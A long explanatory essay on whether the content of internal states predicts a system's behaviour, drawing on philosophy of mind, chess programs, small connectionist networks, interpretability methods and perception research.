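# Does the Content of a System's Internal States Predict Its Behaviour, or Does the Architecture Matter More?

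## The question and the terms it needs

People who study minds, brains and computer models often describe internal states by what those states are about. A neuroscientist reports that a cell in the visual cortex signals a vertical edge. A psychologist explains a decision by the belief that an argument is valid, and an AI researcher finds a pattern of activity in a language model and names it "desperate". These descriptions seem to imply predictions, for example that a system in a state about danger should behave as though there were danger. The question is how often such predictions hold, and how much their success depends on other things, such as where the state sits in the system, what parts of the system use it and what competes with it.

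The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines several ways of using a map of Toronto. A visitor who lines up the printed compass rose with a real compass, and turns right where the map shows a right turn, gets where she is going. If she lines up the rose the wrong way round and follows only half of the right turns, she gets lost every time. She can also use the map to soak up spilled milk. The lines on the paper and the streets they stand for are the same in each case. Someone who knew only what the map showed would have predicted the first outcome and neither of the others. Knowing how accurate the map is would not be enough to predict the outcome either, because a driver who keeps to the highways does as well with a map that gets only the highways right as with a perfect one.

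### Content, vehicle, architecture and label

The *content* of an internal state is what the state is about, or what it represents as true, expressed in words or a formula. Its *vehicle* is the physical or computational thing that carries the content, such as the ink on a map, the firing of a neuron, or a pattern of numbers in a network. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Frances Egan writes that mental representations have both a physical form, which gives them causal powers, and a meaning.

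AI researchers tend to blur the two because they use the word "feature" for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers. In one paper, features are first things inside the network, connected by weights, and a few pages later they are things the network detects, such as a dog's head. In this report, a feature is always a vehicle, meaning a direction or unit in a network's activations (the numbers it computes while running) that someone takes to stand for one thing.

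*Architecture* here means which states can affect which others, and by what operations, including the connections a network learns in training. In AI the word often covers only the designer's blueprint. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, when they call the transformer an architecture and list variants of its parts. In that sense, a network has the same architecture before training, when its output is noise, as it has afterwards. This report includes the learned connections because training sets the strength of every connection, and setting a connection's strength to zero has the same effect as removing it.

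In this wider sense, "the architecture explains it" is trivially true of any behaviour, because the blueprint and the learned connections together determine everything an ordinary network computes from a given input. The claim becomes interesting only when someone names the particular connection, or missing connection, that made the difference.

A *label* is the short description of content that a researcher or a program attaches to a state. It is a *faithful label* if it correctly describes what the state does in the system, and not only what accompanies it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue". It is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Raising its activity moves the model's output towards blue-related ideas, and lowering it moves the output away from them. This effect on the output makes the label faithful, since a neuron with no effect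 on anything could have the same pattern of activity.

### Three questions inside "represents"

To say that a state represents something is usually to answer three different questions at once.

*Is the information there?* *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard cases: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Yetman makes the idea exact with a quantity called mutual information,

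I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the average surprise in learning the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. Take a fair coin and a lamp that lights whenever the coin lands heads. The toss alone is worth one bit of surprise. Nothing is left of it for someone watching the lamp, so the lamp carries the whole bit. This is a low bar. The measure is symmetric, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, and the Toronto map carries information about the ink in stock at the printer's.

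*Does anything read it?* Here, one part of a system reads a state if the part's output depends on that state. This doesn't require understanding. Nothing a traveller does depends on the printer's ink, so that information goes unread. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish "representation formation", where a simple read-out can recover a property from a network's activations, from "representation use", where later computation relies on it. They find that researchers often conflate the two. Reading also comes in degrees, since a state may reach only a few parts of a system. Examples are the states Stephen Stich called subdoxastic, which help to cause beliefs without being beliefs.

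*Does the part of the system that reads the state act as the label suggests?* The visitor with the reversed compass reads the map, and it shapes every turn she takes. The label "Street plan of Toronto" is correct, but the prediction based on it still fails. Her case fits Yetman's account of representation, which requires that the system exploit the information and that doing so enable robust behaviour towards the thing represented. That behaviour can be robust failure as well as robust success.

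### One content, three read-outs

A small calculation shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a simple robot has an internal state made of two numbers. The content "danger nearby", with strength c, lies along the direction d = (1, 0), so the state is c·d = (c, 0). A later stage multiplies each number by the matching weight in w and adds the results, which gives an output of c × (w·d). A positive output drives the robot away from the danger and a negative one drives it closer. A researcher's probe, with weights (1, 0), recovers c exactly.

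| Weights w of the later stage | Probe's reading when c = 3 | Output when c = 3 | Output when c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| (−2, 1) | 3 | −6 | −10 |

The robot with weights (0, 1) stays where it is, the one with (2, 1) retreats, and the one with (−2, 1) heads for the danger, moving faster the greater the danger. The vehicle is the same in all three robots and carries the same amount of information. A researcher who looked only at the state would label it the same way each time.

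Lee and colleagues' definitions sort these cases fairly well. All three robots pass the test for formation, since a linear read-out recovers c without error. The test for use requires that an intervention on the state produce the corresponding change in the output. The (0, 1) robot plainly fails this test. The (−2, 1) robot is harder to classify, because its output follows c reliably but in the wrong direction for the label.

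Other signals can compete with danger through the state's second number. If "food nearby" lies along (0, −1) with a strength of 6 and danger stays at 3, the state is (3, −6). In the robot with weights (2, 1), the output is then 2 × 3 − 6 = 0. The robot stands still, even though its danger signal is as strong as before and is connected to the output as its label suggests.

### How a transformer passes information

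Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Neither of these replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

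vector after a layer = vector before it + attention update + MLP update.

Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" computed at each available position. The better the match, the more the head copies from that position into its update. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second table. Each row in the tables that produce queries, keys and MLP inputs does the same job as w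 in the robot, responding to some directions in the stream and not to others.

Barez and colleagues describe how the parts work together in a small two-layer transformer that is given the sequence A B C A B and should predict C. A head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the final B, a head in the second layer uses that trace to find C and raise its probability, which it can do only because its weights match the trace.

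What a component adds to the stream normally stays there, so every later layer can use it, even if none does. Several components may also add much the same information or carry it by different pathways. Both facts complicate experiments to find out what a state does.

### What each tool can show

A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, though perhaps not in the form the researchers had in mind. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may be detecting the identity of each word, which correlates with its category. A very flexible probe may even learn to compute the property instead of reading it from the activations, which is why Barez and colleagues recommend simple ones.

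A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the pieces as black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but accuracy reached 99 per cent when the researchers used "mine" and "yours" instead. The first probes did poorly because they used the wrong categories, not because the network lacked the information.

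A successful probe also does not show that the system uses the information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on trials where a model had answered incorrectly. In one condition, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right answer with 0.739 accuracy, about 37 times chance.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to look for vehicles without specifying in advance which contents to expect. It approximates each activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where D holds the entries and z gives the amount of each. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the numbers in z, and the second penalty keeps most of those numbers at zero. Researchers label the entries afterwards, typically from the inputs that activate each one most strongly, so a label describes what activates an entry and may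 not describe the entry's effects. Researchers also have ways of scoring the labels.

A dictionary entry for "starts with S" may also fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific entry activates instead. Barez and colleagues add that retraining on the same data from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of the features. It seems safest to treat an entry as a candidate that still needs testing.

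*Ablation* means removing a component or a direction to see what changes. To remove a direction, researchers subtract the part of the state that lies along it. In the robots this turns (3, 0) into (0, 0), so the output of the (2, 1) robot falls from 6 to 0 and the output of the (0, 1) robot does not change. In this toy example, the unchanged output shows that the (0, 1) robot never used the information. The same result in a real network would not show this, because a second copy of the information or another pathway may have kept the behaviour going. A large effect can also mislead if the removal damaged neighbouring information.

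*Patching* replaces an activation instead of removing it. Researchers run the model on one input, replace a chosen activation with its value from a run on another input, let the rest of the computation proceed and measure the change in the output. Replacing (3, 0) with (5, 0) changes the three robots' outputs by 0, +4 and −4, so patching can distinguish systems that a probe cannot. Path patching, a finer version, replaces the value on a single connection between two components. Of all these tools, it bears most directly on architecture because it can show which reader matters. The explanation it gives is rarely complete. According to Barez and colleagues, a *circuit* (a set of connected components that together carry out a task) typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

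*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. A common way to find a direction for refusal is to subtract the model's average activation over prompts it answers from its average over prompts it refuses. Adding or removing this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses. This is good evidence that the direction can influence the output, but weaker evidence about what the model does without steering, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, an added vector can act through unintended pathways.

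The (0, 1) robot shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher steers it by adding (1, 1) to its state, which changes (3, 0) to (4, 1). The probe's reading of danger rises from 3 to 4, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The output rises only because the second number does, since the first number, which represents danger, has no effect on it. But a researcher who looked only at the probe's reading and the output could conclude that danger moves the robot.

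### Views of what content does

Philosophers who agree about how a system is wired may still disagree about what a description of its content adds. Some hold that content explains behaviour. Johan Heemskerk defends this view for neuroscience in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor built a theory of mental representation meant to vindicate the core of everyday talk about beliefs and desires. Others hold that only form and wiring explain behaviour. They start from the idea, found in the same encyclopedia's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, that thoughts have their effects through their form.

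In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan treats content as a useful gloss, which theorists justify partly by how well it serves their explanatory aims. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe her as a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. Another view is that a state's content depends partly on how the system uses that state. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, come close to this view when they define representations as internal components whose function is to carry information and so drive appropriate behaviour. If use partly fixes content, it is doubtful that the robot that heads for the danger ever had a state about danger.

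## A chess program and a small network: predicting from content alone

People who play against a chess computer seldom know how it works, yet they can often guess its next move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) used this fact in *Intentional Systems* to argue for prediction from content. He distinguishes three ways to predict the machine. From the *physical stance*, an observer works from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, she works from the program and assumes that every part works as designed. From the *intentional stance*, she assumes the machine has information about the board and goals such as checkmate, then works out the best move. Dennett thought that the best programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the hardware or the program, so an opponent had to use the intentional stance.

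Such a prediction rarely picks out a single move. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, of which, as Dennett notes in *True Believers* (1981), perhaps half a dozen have any merit. If all 30 were equally likely, the uncertainty about the next move would be log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. Narrowing them to six equally likely moves reduces it to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. The content description thus removes nearly half the uncertainty without anyone examining the program's internal workings.

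One worry is that the method is too easy, since an observer could also "predict" a lectern by crediting it with a desire to stay where it is. Dennett answers that this adds nothing, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do. He also imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, and so predict the exact finger movements of a broker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see this would have missed a real pattern that is easy to state in terms of what brokers believe and want.

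### Newell's knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the AI researcher Allen Newell turned much the same idea into a law of behaviour. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, including circuits, logic and programs. Newell added a level above the program, where a system has only goals, knowledge and a body that can act. Behaviour at this level follows the *principle of rationality*: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

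At the lower levels, behaviour depends on how the components connect, but the knowledge level has no connections to describe because everything the agent knows bears directly on every choice. Newell defines this level so that an observer can predict what an agent will do without knowing its internal structure. His definition is an unusually pure statement of the view that content predicts behaviour and architecture doesn't matter.

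This method carries some risk of circularity. Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour, and an observer who may ascribe anything can fit any behaviour after the fact. But other evidence usually limits what she can ascribe. She can see the chess position the machine is working from, and its goals change little from one move to the next.

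Jerry Fodor made the related claim that the laws of psychology refer to the contents of beliefs and desires, and hold across systems with quite different physical parts. Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, gives an example of such a law. Someone who wants to do A, and believes that doing A requires doing B, tends to want to do B. If Sven wants to visit New Zealand and believes that he needs a visa, he will probably want a visa. The law doesn't refer to neurons, so it could be true of a brain, a computer or one of the Martians.

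### The queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet no representation in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a program could come to play like this. The last column below adds what would make each one behave differently.

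| How the program works | Does it have a state about bringing out the queen? | What would keep the queen at home |
|---|---|---|
| In certain circumstances, it forms the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece | Yes, once it forms the goal | A game in which those circumstances come late |
| It executes the instruction "if it is early in the game, bring out the queen" | No | Nothing, short of changing the program |
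| It considers pieces from the lowest-rated upwards and favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening | No | An early chance for a lesser piece to attack |
| It tries to control the centre with poor tactics, and good opponents exploit them | No | A weak opponent |

When the four programs play ordinary openings against good opponents, the remark predicts their behaviour equally well. This shows that a content description can predict behaviour without picking out a separate inner cause. It does not rule out that some content corresponds to such a cause, since each program has states that represent where the pieces stand and uses them to choose every move.

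Dennett and Cummins disagree about whether the program really thinks that it should get its queen out. For Dennett, a system is a believer in the full sense if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail from the intentional stance. Cummins expects a belief to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in the light of evidence, and a rule that a program merely executes is neither. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it doesn't know a rule about stretching. The disagreement has practical consequences because people may make further predictions if they believe that the program "thinks". One might expect a program that thought it should bring out its queen to change its mind after losing the queen often enough, if it could learn at all. The designer's remark gives no reason to expect this of a program that executes a fixed instruction.

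### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's networks

If one content description can predict behaviour without corresponding to a separate internal state, perhaps many can. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a network to show what that would mean for ordinary talk of beliefs. They argue that such talk assumes *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs are separate, meaningful states that cause other beliefs and behaviour. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may believe both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and either belief would show that the butler's alibi is false. When Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we assume that there is a fact about which belief he used.

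Their Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It judges sentences encoded as strings of 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs have fur" is encoded as 11000011 for dogs and 00001111 for having fur. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias and converts the total into an activity level. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activities. The network has 68 weights and five biases in all.

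Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences, including "Cats have paws" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, including "Fish have fleas". They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two sentences that were not in the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

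Every answer the network gives, such as that dogs have fur, depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which also contributes to many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no separate part of the network represents any one sentence. In their view, it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network used one stored sentence and not another on a particular occasion.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, which stores each proposition as a node with labelled links, this would mean adding one node and leaving the rest alone. Network B instead differs from Network A throughout, and no single difference can be identified as the new belief. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as could indefinitely many others, but they find no feature of the weights and units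 that all these networks share. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, but the corresponding networks don't form one in network theory's terms.

Ramsey and colleagues' argument applies only if human memory works like this, with widely distributed storage and hidden units that have no individual meaning, and only if the network is meant as a theory of cognition and not just of the hardware beneath it. They did not claim that these conditions hold. If both conditions hold, the conclusion is that beliefs don't exist, much as chemists concluded that phlogiston doesn't.

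Even if the conditions hold, the result is a weaker objection to predicting from content than to the existence of beliefs. Someone who knew only which sentences Network A had learned would have predicted its answer to all 16. She could not have predicted the effect of cutting a particular connection, because the list of sentences does not show what else the network would lose. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects that a science can fail to vindicate everyday categories without refuting them. Quantum physics has no category for tables and chairs, but that does not mean there are none. Bogdan (2015) denies that everyday psychology is committed to any definite architecture.

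### Looking for the missing beliefs

Critics have also suggested that the beliefs inside the network are separate but hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden code of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, but they see no reason to expect one.

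A more specific proposal is that beliefs are patterns of activity. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently percentages). These values are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, and each sentence has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than these patterns do. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time and loses it when the input changes.

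This reply works against single points, but perhaps not against the way the points cluster. Suppose the output unit uses the logistic function, as was usual in such networks. If h₁ to h₄ are the hidden activities, v₁ to v₄ the output unit's weights and b its bias, then

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + v₄h₄ + b.

An output above 0.9 requires z > ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and an output below 0.1 requires z < −2.2. So in Network A, Network B and any other network of this design that passes the same test, the true sentences lie on one side of a flat boundary and the false ones on the other, with a gap between them. The networks share this lasting feature of how they respond, but it is coarse, because it gives a vehicle for "true" and "false" and none for the particular belief that dogs have fur.

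The belief might be a *disposition*, the network's standing tendency to produce a certain pattern when it receives the sentence. Dispositions last even when nothing triggers them, as sugar is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the same weights underlie all of the network's dispositions, so, unlike Clouseau's beliefs, one cannot be active while another is idle. That seems right about a single run. One could still retrain the network without "Dogs have legs" and see whether it still accepted "Cats have legs". This would show which sentences mattered to what the network learned, but not which of them it used on a given occasion, which is what the Clouseau example is about.

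Dennett's view suggests a different reply, in which a belief need not be a separate part of the system. If the belief is a pattern in what the system does, as with the brokers, Network A can have it without having a separate state for it. This reply fits the evidence best because it explains why the list of sentences predicts the answers. However, the pattern alone may not settle which of two beliefs Clouseau acted on. Dennett accepts that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a person believes, but his examples are self-deception and other breakdowns of rationality, while Clouseau's inference is ordinary.

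### Form, meaning and the replica

Fodor did not support the network models. He thought that the mind does contain separate, sentence-like states, but that mental processes respond only to the form of these states and not to their meaning. This is his *formality condition*. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, quotes his description of the mechanism as "sensitive solely to syntactic properties". For example, a device could search its memory for two strings of the forms "All A are B" and "All B are C", and then write "All A are C". It needs to detect only that the two Bs match, so it would work just as well on nonsense words.

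*Beliefs as Mental Sentences* uses an imaginary screen to show what it would take for such strings to be beliefs. The small screen sits in the head and displays everything a person believes. If removing it changed nothing, the sentences on it would be a mere by-product. But an inference device might scan the screen, find "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and add "Sven loves pasta". To test whether the display matters, one could perform an ablation by covering the line about Sven's nationality and seeing whether the conclusion still appears.

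If only the form of a mental state affects what it causes, its meaning may seem to have no causal role. Stich drew this conclusion in his *syntactic theory of mind*. On this theory, psychologists should map mental states onto abstract formulas so that causal relations among the states mirror formal relations among the formulas. They need not add what the formulas mean. Stich stresses that a state has its syntax because of how it interacts with other states, and that one could not see this syntax by inspecting a piece of brain in isolation, so syntax is a matter of architecture in this report's terms.

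Stich's *autonomy argument*, which he first published in 1978, supports the theory from another direction. It has two premises:

1. The states that explain a person's behaviour must depend only on that person's current internal physical state, so exact physical replicas share all of them.
2. The ordinary contents of beliefs do not depend only on internal physical state.

The second premise rests on a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Stich believes that Eisenhower played golf. A molecule-for-molecule replica of Stich on a distant planet says the same words but is talking about a different statesman, one Stich has never heard of. One man's belief could therefore be true while the other's was false. If both premises hold, scientific explanations of behaviour should not appeal to ordinary content.

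The three robots in the previous section had the same internal state but behaved differently. Stich and his replica are the reverse case, with different contents and the same bodily movements. If the argument's premises hold, a difference in content need not change what the body does. The argument gives much less reason to doubt predictions about people who live in one world, where nobody has to tell Stich from his replica. Critics have attacked both premises. Fodor granted them and proposed a second kind of content, *narrow content*, which replicas share. Stich replies that narrow content would leave psychologists unable to state many of the generalisations they need.

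A simpler reply is that form can track content. The device that matches Bs doesn't use the meaning of "Italian", but its rule never leads from true sentences to a false one. Maggie believes that all Italians love pasta and learns that everyone at Sven's party is Italian. An observer who understands the sentences predicts that she will conclude that everyone at the party loves pasta. The device writes the same conclusion because the strings match. Whoever designed or trained the system made its handling of strings agree with what the sentences mean, so the observer can predict its conclusions without examining the strings.

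She can do so only for inferences the device is arranged to make. "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven does not love pasta" together imply that Sven is not Italian, but a device given both sentences writes nothing if its only rule is the one about matching Bs. Predicting from content alone fails here because the device has no rule for drawing that conclusion.

### Where knowing the content is not enough

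Newell acknowledged this problem. On his account, an agent that knows some axioms knows everything that follows from them, which is plainly false of people. He called the knowledge level "radically incomplete", meaning that it may fail to predict whole ranges of behaviour. It works well for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers, but it is poorly suited to predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they will have worked out from new axioms after a few minutes. Newell observed that people therefore add some crude facts about processing, such as that others forget and think less well in a hurry. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, similarly held in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts such as belief are meaningful only within approximate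 theories.

Chess engines make it possible to measure how much processing matters. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included several versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero. It earned a rating of 2418 when it chose moves using only its value network, which estimates how good a position is, and 2858 when its networks guided a search of 400 simulations per move. By the usual formula, a gap of 440 points means that the stronger player scores about 93 per cent. The networks had learned nothing new in between. How an engine divides its time also matters. Stockfish earned 2711 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and 2935 with roughly the same total time, 1.5 seconds, for the position as a whole. Newell expressed this dependence on processing by describing a representation as knowledge plus access.

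Errors can also come from what a system never receives. In 1980 Newell gave the example of a chess program that "can't avoid the tie, because it doesn't know about repetition of positions". (A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times.) More than forty years later, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to play without any search, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against human players in fast games. Its input describes the current position and includes a counter for the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, but it contains no earlier positions. An opponent who assumed the network knew the rules of chess and wanted to win would expect it to avoid a third repetition when ahead. It cannot do so without a workaround, because its input doesn't show which positions have already occurred.

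One can always repair the content description afterwards by adding that the network has no information about repetition, and the new description predicts well. But an observer would have to learn this from the input format or from watching the network fail to win games it was winning, because its otherwise excellent play doesn't reveal the gap.

The same network also tends to delay when it is winning. During training, every position with a forced checkmate counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether the mate was two moves away or ten. Several moves can therefore tie for the top score in a won position, and the network may play one after another without finishing the game. Newell's principle can't predict which of these moves the network will choose, because it treats all actions that lead to the goal as equally acceptable. Each move is rational by that standard, yet the game can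 still end in a draw. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine that ranks positions by how far they lie along a single direction from losing to winning. It takes the same kind of input as the first network, can't detect repetition either, and also draws games from winning positions.

The way a system learns can restrict the knowledge it can use. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird examined Soar, a general problem-solving program that learns only by *chunking*, which stores the result of solving a subproblem as a new rule. They found that chunking adequately supported knowledge of how to do things, but left significant questions about knowledge of facts and past episodes.

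Even Network A may be prone to a systematic error. In its eight-digit codes for fur, paws, legs and fleas, at least four digits are 1s. In those for scales, fins and gills, exactly two are. The third digit of the animal code is 1 for fish and 0 for cats and dogs. A simple rule gives the right answer to all 16 training sentences: accept a fish if the property's code has two 1s, accept a cat or dog if it has four or more, and reject everything else. The rule also gets "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales" right, so the network's success on those sentences cannot show whether it learned this rule or something closer to facts about animals. A test with a new word could show the difference. If "wings" had the code 11110000, a network that followed the rule would accept "Dogs have wings", an error no one could have predicted from the list of sentences it had learned.

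## Grammar rules and binocular disparity: states that resemble beliefs but do not act like them

English speakers can tell that "he" is not Bill in "He thinks Bill is a nice guy", but might be in "The woman he married thinks Bill is a nice guy". Few can say why. Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, takes these sentences from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that speakers know the principle behind the difference unconsciously and cannot bring it to mind. On his view, every speaker has an internal state whose content is a rule of grammar. If the content of a state predicts behaviour, someone with that state should behave like someone who believes the rule.

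In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, which came before his syntactic theory of mind, Stich (1978) argues that this expectation is wrong. He gives three examples of *subdoxastic* states, which help to cause beliefs without being beliefs.

### Grammar, depth and pupils

The first example is grammar. People with no training in linguistics can hear a few grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and then sort new ones very consistently, though they can't explain how. Stich assumes for the sake of argument that their minds store the rules of the language one by one, though he rather doubts it.

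The second comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth. Julesz filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random black and white dots and showed one copy to each eye. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical, but when he shifted a block of dots sideways in one copy, the block seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. Neither copy contains any depth cue by itself, so the visual system must be measuring the difference between the two images, called *binocular disparity*. Viewers are unaware of this measurement and notice only that some dots look nearer.

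The third is Eckhard Hess's work on pupils. As Stich describes it, men looked at two nearly identical photographs of the same woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive in the retouched one, but they couldn't say why and generally couldn't find any difference between the pictures.

Hess's finding has not held up well. Cossu, Trupia and Estes (2024), in *Beauty is in the iris*, point out that his 1965 article did not measure attractiveness at all, and that he reported no statistics for the unpublished study he described in 1975. Later studies disagreed with one another. Cossu and colleagues' own experiments, which were larger than the earlier ones they review, point the other way. When 252 people chose between two photographs of the same person, they picked the one with *small* pupils 60 per cent of the time. In another experiment, 257 students gave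 faces with small pupils an average of 51.8 out of 100 and faces with large pupils 48.0. The likely reason is that a small pupil leaves more of the iris showing, which makes the eye look brighter. (Some of Hess's claims about viewers' own pupils have done better. De Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess*, confirmed that pupils widen during mental effort.)

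Stich's example requires only that pupil size can influence people who don't notice it, and there is better evidence for that. *We unconsciously pay more attention to someone who has dilated pupils* (Young, 2022) reports experiments by Clara Colombatto and Brian Scholl in which faces gradually became visible on a screen. Participants became aware of faces sooner when the pupils were large, but only two of the 60 said they had noticed any difference in the eyes. For *Judging a book by its cover*, Wiseman and Watt (2010) issued a book with two covers that differed only in the size of the pictured woman's pupils. A larger share of men than of women chose the large-pupil cover, and no one who tried to guess the experiment's purpose got it right.

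The dispute over direction is also relevant to what content can predict, because the label "these pupils are larger" would be accurate for the viewer's state whether that state made the face more attractive or less. Researchers had to run experiments to find out which effect it had.

### Two marks of belief

According to Stich, beliefs have two features that these states lack. One is *access to consciousness*. If a cooperative adult believes that p and someone asks her whether p is true, she will normally say yes. Even if she is paralysed or wants to lie, she will normally be aware of the answer. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs that psychoanalysts describe by adding the condition that no mechanism is blocking the usual process.

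The pupil example fits this test less well than the others, because some of Hess's viewers might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. Stich compares this with asking a woman her mother's maiden name. She recalls a belief she already had, while a viewer asked about the pupils seems to form a new one.

The second feature is *inferential integration*. Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. People don't draw every inference open to them, and some they draw are invalid, but the number of possible inferences is huge. A subdoxastic state may also take part in inferences, but only in a narrow range.

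### "If r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken"

Stich illustrates the second feature with a rule of grammar, r. He imagines several people who believe that if r is a rule of their language, Chomsky is seriously mistaken.

| Person | Stores r for use in speech | Believes r | Concludes that Chomsky is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speaker | Yes | No | No |
| Linguist who has worked out r | Yes | Yes | Probably |
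| Linguist who believes r by mistake | No | Yes | Probably |

Whether speakers draw the conclusion depends on whether they believe the rule, not on whether they have stored it. An ordinary speaker stores the rule r and believes that if r is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but she doesn't conclude that he is. If asked, she will say she doesn't know. Training in linguistics doesn't help by itself. A linguist may believe that no rule of a certain kind has some property, while using a rule of that kind that does have it every time she speaks. She may give up her generalisation when she comes to believe the rule, but never just because she has stored it.

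Newell's knowledge level gives the wrong prediction here, because at that level a speaker who knows r and the conditional also knows that Chomsky is mistaken. Yet if r is the principle about "he" and "Bill", its content does predict how she will understand thousands of sentences she has never heard. This works for understanding speech and judging sentences because those processes read the stored rule, but not for general reasoning, which doesn't read it.

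The disparity state is even more isolated. Let d be the proposition that a certain dot's image lies five seconds of arc (5/3600 of a degree) nearer the nose in the left eye than in the right. For small angles, the difference in depth that produces a given disparity is roughly

depth difference ≈ δD²/a,

where δ is the disparity in radians, D is the viewing distance and a is the distance between the eyes, about 6.5 centimetres. Five seconds of arc corresponds to about a tenth of a millimetre at half a metre, and to about nine millimetres at five metres. To recover depth, the visual system therefore has to combine disparity with information about distance. The disparity state does combine with other states, but only with a few kinds and for a few purposes.

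Someone who *believes* d can infer much more from it. If she has bet ten dollars on d, she can conclude that she has won. She can acquire the belief in many ways, such as from an instrument, from a person she trusts, or from any other belief p together with "if p, then d". None of these will give her the disparity state, so a viewer who learns d from an instrument will not see the dot stand out. Stich thinks probably no belief can lead to that state by inference.

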